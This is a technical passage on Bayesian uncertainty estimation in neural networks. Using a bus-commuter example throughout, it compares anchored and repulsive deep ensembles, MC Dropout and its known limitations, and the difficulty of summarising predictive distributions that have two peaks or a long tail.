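Suppose the commuter has logged two five o'clock rides, of 38 and 42 minutes. The noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so σ² = 16. Her prior for the average ride at that hour has a mean of 30 minutes and a variance of 8. The penalty factor is then 16/8 = 2, and the minimiser is

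θ = (ỹ₁ + ỹ₂ + 2θ̃) / 4

The member's prediction is halfway between the average of the perturbed targets and the anchor. If the noise turns the two targets into 44 and 40 minutes and the anchor is 27 minutes, the member predicts 34.5 minutes.

Over many members, the predictions average (40 + 30)/2 = 35 minutes. The average of the two perturbed targets has a variance of 16/2 = 8, and so does the anchor. Each has a weight of one half in a member's prediction, so the variance of the predictions is 8/4 + 8/4 = 4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior also has a mean of 35 and a variance of 1/(2/16 + 1/8) = 4. The members are independent draws from this posterior, so each should have a weight of 1/M.

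Leaving out either source of randomness makes the spread too narrow:

| What differs between members | Spread (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters only, as in a Deep Ensemble | 0 |
| Noise added to the targets | 1.4 |
| Anchors | 1.4 |
| Noise added to the targets, and anchors | 2.0 |

### Prior functions and anchors in neural networks

The modeller can apply this procedure to a neural network in two ways. The first penalises the distance between the trained parameters and the anchor, as above. The second uses the anchor as the parameters of a separate, fixed network, called a prior function, and trains another network so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the perturbed targets, with a penalty on large parameters. Both versions give the same draws for linear models, but they differ for neural networks, where neither is exact.

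*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that prior functions worked significantly better than anchored parameters in its reinforcement learning experiments, where a program learned by trial and error. The paper suggests that a prior is easier to express through a network's few outputs than through its many parameters. A separate prior function also lets the modeller choose starting parameters that make training easy.

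The δ in He and colleagues' method is a prior function whose covariance they chose to supply the missing term. They point out that the original prior-function method does not account for the difference between K and Θ. Its variance in the infinite-width limit therefore also cannot exceed that of the posterior under Θ.

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use anchors without adding noise to the targets. They call the method anchored ensembling. If the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian functions of the parameters, the members' covariance is

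Σ_post Σ_prior⁻¹ Σ_post

instead of the correct Σ_post. In the bus example this is 4 × 4/8 = 2, which matches the 1.4-minute spread in the table. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would correct it. With an anchor variance of 16 instead of 8, the members' variance would be 16/4 = 4. But the right amount of widening depends on how precisely the data determine each parameter, which a modeller rarely knows for a neural network. Pearce and colleagues therefore draw the anchors from the prior and accept that the variance will generally be too small.

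The error disappears for parameters that the data don't constrain. If one parameter matters only for rides after midnight and the log contains none, each member keeps its anchor value and the spread correctly equals that of the prior. Anchoring is also exact when the data fix some combinations of parameters completely and leave the others at their prior. Pearce and colleagues argue that neural networks come close to this situation because they have many redundant parameters. On small problems, they found that the predictive distributions of anchored ensembles looked very similar to those from exact methods.

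Even a large relative error in the spread may have little effect on the predictions. With 256 five o'clock rides, the posterior standard deviation of the average would be 0.25 minutes, while the anchored ensemble's spread would be only 0.02. Because the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the predictive interval for a single ride would be almost the same with either value.

### Why more members do not correct the spread

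As in the two-basin example, adding members doesn't change the value the spread converges to, which is 2.3 minutes in the infinite-width example.

Wild and colleagues explain what is missing by treating the whole distribution of members, Q, as the thing that training optimises. They consider the objective

L(Q) = average loss under Q + λ KL(Q, P)

Here λ is a weight, unrelated to the prior variance above. P is the prior, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) measures how far Q is from it. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of all the data and λ is 1, the Q that minimises this objective is the posterior. Training separate networks by gradient descent corresponds to λ = 0, which removes the only term that favours a spread-out Q.

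For the two five o'clock rides, λ = 1 gives a Gaussian with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With λ = 0, every member ends at 40, unless the loss has many minima, in which case each member ends in the one its random start leads to.

Unequal weights don't seem to help much either. Jordahn and colleagues used stacking to fit weights on held-out photographs, and the fitted weights were almost exactly equal. Their normalised entropy, which is 1 when all weights are equal, was 0.99997 and 0.99999 on two datasets. In an ensemble of 20, the lower score would correspond to weights that typically differ from 1/20 by about 1% of that value. So equal weights were close to the best choice for predicting similar photographs. The test did not cover plausible networks that training never produced.

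More members can still improve predictions. Jordahn and colleagues found that test log-likelihood rose with ensemble size on all four of their datasets.

### Repulsion between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, change the training so that members push each other apart. They argue that nothing in an ordinary ensemble stops members from ending at the same solution, so extra members may add little. Their update for the parameters of member i is

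θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε [∇ log p(θᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(θᵢ,θⱼ) / Σⱼ k(θᵢ,θⱼ)]

where ε is the step size and the gradients are with respect to θᵢ. The similarity k(θᵢ,θⱼ) = exp(−|θᵢ − θⱼ|²/h) is close to 1 for nearby members and falls towards zero with distance. The first term in the brackets moves each member towards higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from its neighbours.

The second term sets the strength of the repulsion by estimating the gradient of the members' log density, so the two terms balance when the members are distributed like the posterior. For example, the posterior for the five o'clock rides has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 2, so the inward pull on a member at 37 is (37 − 35)/2² = 0.5. If the members are packed around 35 with a standard deviation of 1, the outward push is (37 − 35)/1² = 2, so this member moves outwards. The forces balance when the members' standard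 deviation reaches 2. This argument requires an accurate estimate of the members' density, so the proof of convergence applies only as the number of members goes to infinity.

Repulsion between parameters can also push members towards different parameters that give the same predictions, which does not increase the spread. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion between predictions, measured on batches of training inputs. According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), other researchers have applied repulsion to the networks' internal features or to the gradients of their outputs with respect to the inputs.

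In a small regression problem with a gap between two clusters of data, an ensemble with repulsion between predictions gave uncertainty close to that of HMC. An ordinary ensemble and one with repulsion between parameters were both too confident in the gap. Wilson and Izmailov found that an ordinary ensemble came close to HMC in a similar test, so this failure does not always occur.

On images, the benefit depended on the dataset. D'Angelo and Fortuin measured how well each ensemble distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, using either the entropy of its average prediction or the disagreement between its members. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. These are the results for one of their three ways of estimating the members' density:

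| Training images | Ensemble | Accuracy | Score from entropy | Score from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Clothing | Parameters repel | 91.2% | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Clothing | Predictions repel | 91.3% | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| Small photographs | Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Small photographs | Parameters repel | 85.9% | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Small photographs | Predictions repel | 84.9% | 0.791 | 0.758 |

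On the photographs, repulsion between predictions made disagreement a better signal, but it made entropy a worse signal and reduced accuracy. Repulsion between parameters changed little on either dataset, which is consistent with Wild and colleagues' results for small ensembles.

### Disagreement in large networks

Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from a simple case in which each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. If single networks have a spread of 3 minutes, averages of nine independent networks have a spread of 3/√9 = 1 minute. With larger groups, the spread of the averages approaches zero, although the modeller has no more data than before. The networks within each group still disagree, but this can't be detected by comparing the group averages.

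Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on small photographs, which he divided into groups of one to 12. As the groups got larger, their averages disagreed less, and this disagreement became less reliable for identifying unfamiliar images.

He suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally, by averaging over many units that would disagree if each made its own prediction. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks to classify digits, at several widths. Wider networks had similar accuracy but lower mutual information, the measure of disagreement from the previous section, on both digits and pictures of clothing. Anyone who uses mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty would therefore get a lower value because the networks are wider. Even so, the wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so their uncertainty still ranked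 the images well.

Kirsch then searched a single wide network for ten subnetworks that fitted the training digits but used different connections. They disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. This is consistent with his hypothesis, but the search favoured subnetworks that differed from one another, so it may have produced some of the disagreement. Kirsch says the results don't prove that internal averaging causes the collapse.

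He also links the collapse to neural tangent kernel theory, arguing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. The formula from He et al. shows that this is true only if the starting function is zero. Otherwise each trained network keeps the term f₀(x) − a(x)f₀(X) from its starting function f₀, and in the bus example the spread is still 2.3 minutes at infinite width.

### Ensemble variance as sensitivity to network size

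*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a case in which the starting function is zero. Each ensemble member has its own D random features of the input. These stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into a prediction. Each member is overparameterised, meaning that D is larger than the number of records N and the member can fit every target exactly.

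They prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The ensemble variance at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely large model. They interpret this variance as how much the prediction would change with a bigger network. The variance need not indicate how much the prediction would change with more data.

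If the features are Gaussian, the variance has a simple formula:

ensemble variance = v(x) × (Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y) / (D − N − 1)

Here K is the kernel matrix of the features at the training inputs, and v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The ensemble variance is proportional to v(x), so it correctly ranks inputs from most to least certain. But its size also depends on the number of features. For typical targets drawn from this Gaussian process, Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y is about N. With 6 records and 200 features, the ensemble variance is then about 6/193, or 3%, of the posterior variance, so the spread is about 18% as wide as it should be. With 2,000 features, it is about 5% as wide.

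The targets also affect the ensemble variance. Doubling every target doubles the spread, and if all targets are zero, the members agree everywhere. The posterior variance v(x) is the same in each case because it depends only on where the training inputs are.

For more realistic features, the ensemble variance may not even be proportional to v(x). Dern and colleagues fitted models with 200 rectified linear units, a kind of feature common in neural networks, to six data points. The ensemble variance and the posterior variance differed substantially across the input range, so multiplying the ensemble variance by a constant would not have made the two match.

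Experiments with trained neural networks support the part of this account that concerns the average prediction. On housing data with 12,000 records, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles had about the same prediction error as a single network with the same total number of parameters. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that the averaged predictions of four image classifiers correlated strongly with those of one classifier four times as wide. The result about variance comes from models whose features don't change during training, so it may not hold exactly for ordinary networks.

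The spread can depend heavily on the starting function, as the contrast with He and colleagues' calculation shows. In the bus example, subtracting half of the starting function from each network would reduce the spread from 2.3 to 1.1 minutes, and subtracting all of it would reduce the spread to zero. The average prediction and the data would be the same in both cases.

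## What the spread of MC Dropout measures

The spread of MC Dropout measures how much one trained network's prediction changes when random subsets of its units are switched off. It depends on the share of units the modeller chooses to switch off and on how the network divides its prediction among its units. More data can reduce the spread, but the basic method doesn't ensure that it shrinks as fast as a posterior's spread would.

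### From dropout to an approximate posterior

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At every training step, it switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability r, the dropout rate, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. It usually also multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − r) to keep the average signal the same. For prediction, all the units normally stay on, and the network gives a single answer.

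*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on during prediction as well as training. The modeller passes the same input through the network T times, with a new random dropout mask each time, and averages the T outputs with equal weights. The total variance is the variance of the outputs plus a constant noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten could give a reasonable estimate.

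They justify this by variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In their family, the weights of layer i are

Wᵢ = Mᵢ × diag(zᵢ)

Training adjusts the matrix Mᵢ. Each entry of zᵢ is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise, and a 0 removes all of one unit's connections to the next layer. Let q be the resulting distribution over networks. The best q minimises the average negative log-likelihood under q plus the KL divergence of q from the prior, which is Wild and colleagues' objective with λ = 1.

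Dropout training already draws one random mask per record, which gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. Gal and Ghahramani approximate the KL term by a penalty on squared weights, which is also common practice. A network trained with dropout and this penalty therefore needs no retraining, although the derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that the dropout loss is not strictly the standard variational objective.

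On ten regression datasets, MC Dropout had a better test log-likelihood than both of the approximate Bayesian methods that Gal and Ghahramani compared it with. On Boston house prices, it scored −2.46, against −2.57 and −2.90. The same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59, slightly worse than −2.57, so MC Dropout's advantage on this dataset came from dropout. Yet the dropout rates were only 0.05 or 0.005. With 50 hidden units and a rate of 0.005, about 78% of passes drop no hidden units.

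### Where the equal weights enter

Equal weights are correct for random draws from q, so what matters is how closely q resembles the posterior. In a layer of K units, a mask that leaves k of them on has probability

(1 − r)^k × r^(K−k)

This formula does not include the thinned network's likelihood. Suppose two masks leave the same number of units on, but one gives a log-likelihood of −100 and the other −110. MC Dropout draws them equally often. Treating the mask as unknown and updating its probability by Bayes' rule would make the first about 22,000 times as probable as the second. Training adjusts the shared weights to lower the average loss over all masks, but it never changes how often each mask occurs. Kachman and colleagues' loss-based weights are an attempt to change that.

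*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) argues that MC Dropout in effect changes the model by giving every parameter a random on/off switch. It uses a single best estimate for the parameters and draws the switches from their prior, without updating them on the data. Suppose one unit carries nearly all the information about the departure time. A Bayesian analysis of the new model would give its switch a probability near 1 of being on, but MC Dropout with a rate of 0.5 turns the unit off in half the passes. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, connects dropout to a different prior, the spike-and-slab, which gives a parameter a positive probability of being exactly zero.

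### A finite set of networks

Le Folgoc and colleagues also object that MC Dropout can assign zero probability to the true solution. They simulated data from a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped functions, then fitted a model of the same form. Dropout either keeps or drops each of the ten terms, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and none of them matched the true function. The exact posterior for this problem is a Gaussian, which has positive density everywhere.

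A Deep Ensemble also gives the true function zero probability, and one of the 1,024 functions could still predict almost as well as the truth. The locations of the point masses are a more serious problem than the zero probability. Suppose a model has two parameters and training sets them to 3 and 2. Ignoring rescaling, a dropout rate of 0.5 puts a quarter of the probability on each of (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), however precisely the data determine the parameters. The method's design produces the differences between these four settings, so they need not match what the data leave uncertain.

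The same construction limits how far MC Dropout can explore. Every mask removes parts of a single set of trained weights, so the thinned networks share the solution that training run found. In the two-basin example, a network trained into basin A predicts that a five o'clock ride will take 30 minutes, and its masked versions will probably predict something near 30. Running more passes does not replace a second training run, which might end in B. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly include Deep Ensembles but not MC Dropout in their list of methods that explore several basins.

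*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares MC Dropout and a Deep Ensemble on small photographs, with the same network architecture. On heavily corrupted photographs, both had an accuracy of about 58%, but the disagreement score was 0.088 for MC Dropout and 0.176 for the Deep Ensemble. MC Dropout was also less well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ensemble. It still improved on a single network, and it required much less computation than an ensemble.

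### A layer of 100 units

Ian Osband raised the standard objection to MC Dropout in 2016, using a network with one linear layer. Suppose such a network estimates a commuter's average wait at the bus stop, which is 10 minutes. The layer has 100 units, and each contributes 0.1 minutes to the prediction when all of them are on.

At a dropout rate of 0.5, rescaling doubles the contribution of the units that stay on. Each unit then contributes 0 or 0.2 minutes with equal probability, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes. The 100 units are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 × √100 = 1 minute. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each unit contributes 0 with probability 0.1 and 0.111 minutes otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.033 minutes, and the total's is 0.33 minutes. For a dropout rate r, the total's standard deviation in this example is √(r/(1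 − r)) minutes.

The number of waits in her log does not enter the calculation. If single waits vary with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the posterior for the average (with a flat prior) narrows as she records more of them:

| Waits logged | Posterior standard deviation | Spread at rate 0.5 | Spread at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 144 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
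| 1,600 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the spread is half the correct width after four waits and ten times the correct width after 1,600. The objection is therefore that MC Dropout's spread has the right size only by coincidence, not that it always understates uncertainty.

The example takes the layer's weights as given. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct Osband's calculation of the weights that training would find. Without rescaling, and with ȳ as the average of the targets, minimising squared error gives every unit the weight

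w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r)

This gives a prediction of 9.9 minutes and a spread of 0.99 for the commuter's layer at a dropout rate of 0.5, so training the weights changes almost nothing here. The trained weights depend on the average wait, but not on how many waits she has logged or how much they vary.

Verdoja and Kyrki confirmed this with 500 units and 3,200 targets that averaged 10. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the spread was 0.46 when the targets had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.50 when they had a standard deviation of 10. The correct standard deviations for the average are 0.018 and 0.18, so MC Dropout overstated the uncertainty in both cases.

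Under the formula, the spread is also proportional to the average target, ȳ. If the commuter subtracted 10 minutes from every wait before training, both ȳ and the spread would be zero, although her data would be equally informative. Adding a constant term to the last layer can have a similar effect. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger, nonlinear network on noisy targets with a constant average of 0.5. When the last layer had a constant term, training set that term to 0.5 and the other weights to zero, which removed the spread.

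### Learned weights and fitted rates

In more complicated networks, new data can change the spread by changing the weights. If ten units contributed 1 minute each, instead of 100 contributing 0.1, the spread at a dropout rate of 0.5 would be 3.2 minutes. The expected squared error under dropout is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance across masks, so training discourages concentrating the prediction in a few units and tends to reduce the spread at the training inputs, as far as the network can while still fitting the data.

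This pressure doesn't depend on the number of records. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that copying the whole dataset leaves the distribution of masked networks unchanged if the dropout rate and the penalty stay the same, whereas a posterior would narrow. Foong and colleagues note that a fixed prior requires a weaker penalty as the dataset grows. In the one-layer example, this makes the mismatch slightly worse, because a weaker penalty allows larger weights and therefore a wider spread.

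Weights can also compensate for the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The spreads differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. The one-layer formula predicts a difference of 50%. The rate still matters in many applications. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which classifies the shapes of galaxies, higher rates gave higher uncertainty on average, and the researchers chose 0.5 "arbitrarily", following convention. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists strong sensitivity to such choices among the published criticisms of the method.

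Defenders of MC Dropout reply that the modeller should fit the rate to the data. One way is to try several rates and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on held-out records, but this is slow for large networks. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, instead adjust the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. They replace each on/off switch with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one end, so that small changes in the rate have a smooth effect on the loss. For each layer, they add the following to the average loss, up to a constant factor:

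(1/N) × [½ l²(1 − r)|M|² − K H(r)]

Here l is a setting of the prior, and H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r) is the entropy of one switch, which is largest at r = 0.5. The entropy term therefore pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its factor of 1/N weakens it as the number of records grows, and the data can then push the rate towards zero.

*Concrete Dropout* tests fitted dropout rates on a noisy straight line, with between 10 and 10,000 training points. As the training set grew, the fitted rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread fell too. This answers the claim that MC Dropout cannot respond to more data, but it doesn't show that the response is large enough. By the one-layer formula, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the spread, while 1,000 times as much data should make a posterior about 32 times narrower. Changes in the weights would have to account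 for the rest of the narrowing. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also notes that fitting the rate gives no guarantee about the error relative to exact inference.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Foong and colleagues prove another limit, which fitting the dropout rate cannot remove. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, if dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance across masks is a convex function of the input. At any point on a straight line between two inputs, the variance is therefore no higher than the value found by linear interpolation between the variances at the two ends.

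The proof is short. Hidden unit i computes aᵢ(x), a linear function of the input plus a constant, and passes on max(0, aᵢ(x)). If wᵢ is its randomly masked output weight, the variance of the prediction is

Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) × max(0, aᵢ(x))²

The variances add because the masks switch units off independently. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex, and the sum of these terms is convex too.

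Suppose the commuter has logged many rides around 7:00 and 17:00 but none in between. If the spread is 1 minute at 7:00 and 2 minutes at 17:00, the variances are 1 and 4. The variance at noon can then be at most 2.5, which is a spread of about 1.6 minutes. This bound holds for any rate, prior or training method.

A convex variance would be acceptable if the exact posterior also had one, as it does in Bayesian linear regression. Foong and colleagues checked whether this holds for a network with 50 hidden units, using two clusters of points. HMC and the corresponding infinite-width Gaussian process agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them. MC Dropout gave about the same uncertainty in the gap as at the data.

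The theorem does not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs, some MC Dropout distribution can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. But training may not reach that distribution. In networks of several depths, MC Dropout's standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's between the clusters, and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a better result for a related method, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. With three layers, that method showed clear uncertainty in a gap, though less than HMC did.

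Foong and colleagues also tested whether the spread could guide data collection. They started with five records about ship engines and repeatedly added the record with the highest predicted variance, until they had added 50. With one hidden layer, MC Dropout's test error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 when they added records at random. The Gaussian process's error was 0.04 when they used its variance to select records, compared with 0.12 for random selection. MC Dropout kept selecting records from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. With three hidden layers, it did slightly better than random selection (0.38 against 0.43).

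Beyond the edge of the training data, the spread depends on the type of unit. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example, it grew with distance from the data for rectified linear units but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose outputs level off. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested MC Dropout and three other neural network methods on three synthetic classification datasets. All four methods were reasonably well calibrated on test data similar to the training data, but none was consistently uncertain far from it.

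### Recent applications

MC Dropout's intervals can still contain the true values more often than a Deep Ensemble's. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares the two methods on networks that predict the results of simulated car-bumper crashes. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean contained 100% of the true values for MC Dropout with fitted dropout rates, and 42.2% for an ensemble of ten networks, although the ensemble's average error was smaller (2.89% against 4.50%). The ensemble's intervals were clearly too narrow, but coverage of 100% doesn't show whether MC Dropout's were wider than necessary.

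Results in genomics depended on the type of data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) trained MC Dropout networks, ensembles of ten networks and variational Bayesian networks to similar accuracy and compared them. In one test, the networks predicted which of six proteins binds to a DNA sequence, and the researchers swapped half the labels of two proteins. MC Dropout's spread typically rose about 70-fold for those two proteins and about threefold for the other four. The ensemble's rose about 28-fold and 12-fold, so it singled out the affected proteins less clearly. This makes MC Dropout's spread a useful warning, though not necessarily an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Swapped labels are noise, and with a well-specified posterior, noise would show up in the average prediction instead of in disagreement between networks.

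Saran and colleagues also applied networks trained on human RNA to coronavirus genomes. They scored each method by how well its uncertainty separated viral from human sequences, with 1 being perfect. MC Dropout scored 0.89, the variational networks 0.87 and the ensemble 0.84.

MC Dropout's uncertainty estimates were much worse when the task was identifying cell types from gene activity. Its accuracy was 98–99% on balanced data, but the predicted probabilities had a median spread of 0.14 to 0.22. Cutting the training examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587 did not change MC Dropout's uncertainty about that type, but it raised the variational networks' uncertainty about 50-fold. The large spread may be due to the network having only ten units per layer and a fixed dropout rate of 0.3. By the one-layer formula, switching off units at that rate varies the output by about 21% of its value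 with ten units and about 7% with 100.

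## Predictive distributions with two peaks or a long tail

The spread reduces the members' disagreement to a single number. A bell-shaped predictive distribution can have the same standard deviation as one with two separate peaks or a long tail, so an ensemble with the right standard deviation can still be misleading about which outcomes to expect.

### Two sources of a second peak

Suppose the commuter's bus crosses a lifting bridge. The bus runs on time on the 70% of mornings when the bridge is down, and 10 minutes late on the 30% when it is up. Delays vary around each value with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, so their distribution has peaks at 0 and 10 minutes. Both peaks remain however many rides she logs, which makes the second peak aleatoric.

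Now suppose the operator opens a route that she has never taken. Networks in one basin, with posterior probability 0.7, predict no delay, and networks in another, with posterior probability 0.3, predict a 10-minute delay. The predictive distribution is the same as before, but the second peak now comes from epistemic uncertainty. A few rides would show which networks are right and remove one of the peaks.

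An ensemble whose members each output one Gaussian can show the epistemic peak but not the aleatoric one. With plenty of data, the Gaussian that minimises the negative log-likelihood has the mean and variance of the outcomes themselves. For the bridge, these are

mean = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3
variance = 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.3 × 10² = 21.25

Every well-trained member predicts this same wide Gaussian, so their average is that Gaussian whatever the weights. But on the new route, some members predict a narrow Gaussian centered at 0 and others predict one centered at 10, so their average has two peaks.

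Disagreement between members doesn't always produce a second peak. The average of two Gaussian densities with the same standard deviation has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In the first bus example, the three members have means of 27, 30 and 33 minutes and standard deviations of about 3 minutes, and their average has a single peak.

Networks that predict classes avoid the limits of a Gaussian output. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies Deep Ensembles to El Niño forecasts, illustrates the method with three classes. If the commuter sorted delays into short, medium and long, one network could assign them probabilities of 70%, 0% and 30%. Ten networks would have the same average if seven were certain of a short delay and three of a long one. The average shows both peaks, but only comparing the members shows whether individual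 networks are uncertain or disagree with each other.

### Reducing two peaks to a mean and a standard deviation

An ensemble with members in both basins loses the second peak if the modeller replaces the average of the members' distributions with a single Gaussian, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do. For the new route, that Gaussian has a mean of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 4.6 minutes. It gives a 45% chance of a delay between 2 and 8 minutes, but under the two-peaked distribution the chance is about 3 in 100,000.

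The next table compares several predictions, assuming that delays follow the two-peaked distribution. The intervals are the shortest that contain 95% of the predicted probability. The last column gives the average negative log-likelihood per ride, where lower is better.

| Predicted distribution | 95% interval or intervals (minutes) | Share of rides inside | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
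| Both peaks, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.1 and 9.2 to 10.8 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Both peaks, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.2 to 1.2 and 9.5 to 10.5 | 89% | 1.5 |
| One Gaussian, from weights 0.7 and 0.3 | −6.0 to 12.0 | 100% | 2.9 |
| One Gaussian, from weights 0.9 and 0.1 | −5.0 to 7.0 | 70% | 3.4 |
| First peak only | −1.0 to 1.0 | 67% | 60.7 |

Missing the second peak is by far the most harmful error. An ensemble whose members are all in the first basin predicts 0 ± 1 minutes and misses every late ride, and late rides make up 30% of the total. Users can't detect this problem from the narrow interval. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) also describes this danger.

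Wrong weights do little harm if the prediction keeps both peaks, but they do more if it is summarised as a Gaussian. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 move the mean towards 0 and reduce the standard deviation to 3.0, so the interval ends at 7 minutes and excludes all the late rides.

With the correct weights, the Gaussian summary makes the interval too wide. A coverage test would show that the interval contains a larger share of rides than stated, but it would not show that the middle is empty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore calls coverage a partial diagnostic and recommends adding proper scoring rules, which on average give the true distribution a better score than any other. The negative log-likelihood is one such rule.

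Reporting percentiles instead of a standard deviation doesn't reveal the gap between the peaks either. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the two-peaked distribution are −0.9 and 10.7 minutes. The interval between them has the right coverage but still includes the delays in the gap, which almost never happen. To show the gap, the modeller has to report two intervals or plot the whole distribution.

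### A long tail

A Gaussian can also be a poor summary of a distribution with one peak. Suppose the wait for a replacement bus, in hours, is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The central 95% of waits lie between 0.14 and 7.1 hours. The mean wait is 1.65 hours and the standard deviation is 2.16 hours, so a Gaussian summary gives a 95% interval from −2.6 to 5.9 hours.

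Almost a third of that interval consists of negative waits, which are impossible. Its coverage is still 96%, because the error at the bottom offsets the error at the top. All the misses are long waits, and the Gaussian becomes less accurate further into the tail. It gives a wait of more than 8.3 hours a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the true probability is 17 in 1,000.

Adding members with Gaussian outputs would not help, since each would learn the same mean and variance. Training the members to predict the logarithm of the wait would solve the problem here, because the logarithm is Gaussian.

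A long tail can also occur when ensemble members predict different noise levels. Suppose two equally weighted members both predict a Gaussian with a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5. The average of the two distributions has a standard deviation of 3.6, with 1.5% of its probability more than three standard deviations from the mean. A single Gaussian with the same standard deviation has only 0.27% there.

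### Training an ensemble on data with two branches

*Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles* (Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues, 2026) studies an aleatoric second peak. In its simulated data, the output follows a single line at both ends of the input range and splits into two mirror-image arcs in the middle. An unmeasured variable, like the position of the commuter's bridge, can create this pattern.

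The first model was a Bayesian network with 50 hidden units, trained by MCMC under the assumption of Gaussian noise. Its predicted mean ran between the arcs, where there were no data. The Gaussian likelihood caused this failure because it allows only one peak around each network's prediction. Equal weighting and the choice of networks were not to blame, since MCMC draws the networks from the posterior.

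A mixture density network can represent the two arcs by outputting the weights, means and variances of several Gaussians. However, the modeller must choose the maximum number of peaks in advance, and training may leave some of them unused. Winheim and colleagues propose an alternative called DENSE, an ensemble in which each member outputs a single number.

DENSE trains all its members together. At each step it pairs every input with every member's prediction and compares the resulting points with the training data. The loss measures how differently the two sets of points are distributed over the plane. If all members followed the middle line, the loss would be high because the predictions would leave both arcs empty. With two members, each learned one of the arcs.

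Equal weights suit DENSE because training distributes the members according to the data, but these weights limit the probabilities it can represent. Two members can only represent a 50/50 split, and the commuter's 70/30 split would need ten members.

On the two-arc data, DENSE had a total negative log-likelihood of 354, about the same as the 350 of LipNet, a single network that outputs several points. But DENSE took 29 seconds to train, while LipNet took 2.7. Winheim and colleagues did not run a Deep Ensemble on this data, arguing that its Gaussian outputs would make it fail in the same way as the MCMC network. That follows from the loss, but only for Deep Ensembles with Gaussian outputs, and a modeller could also build one from mixture density networks.

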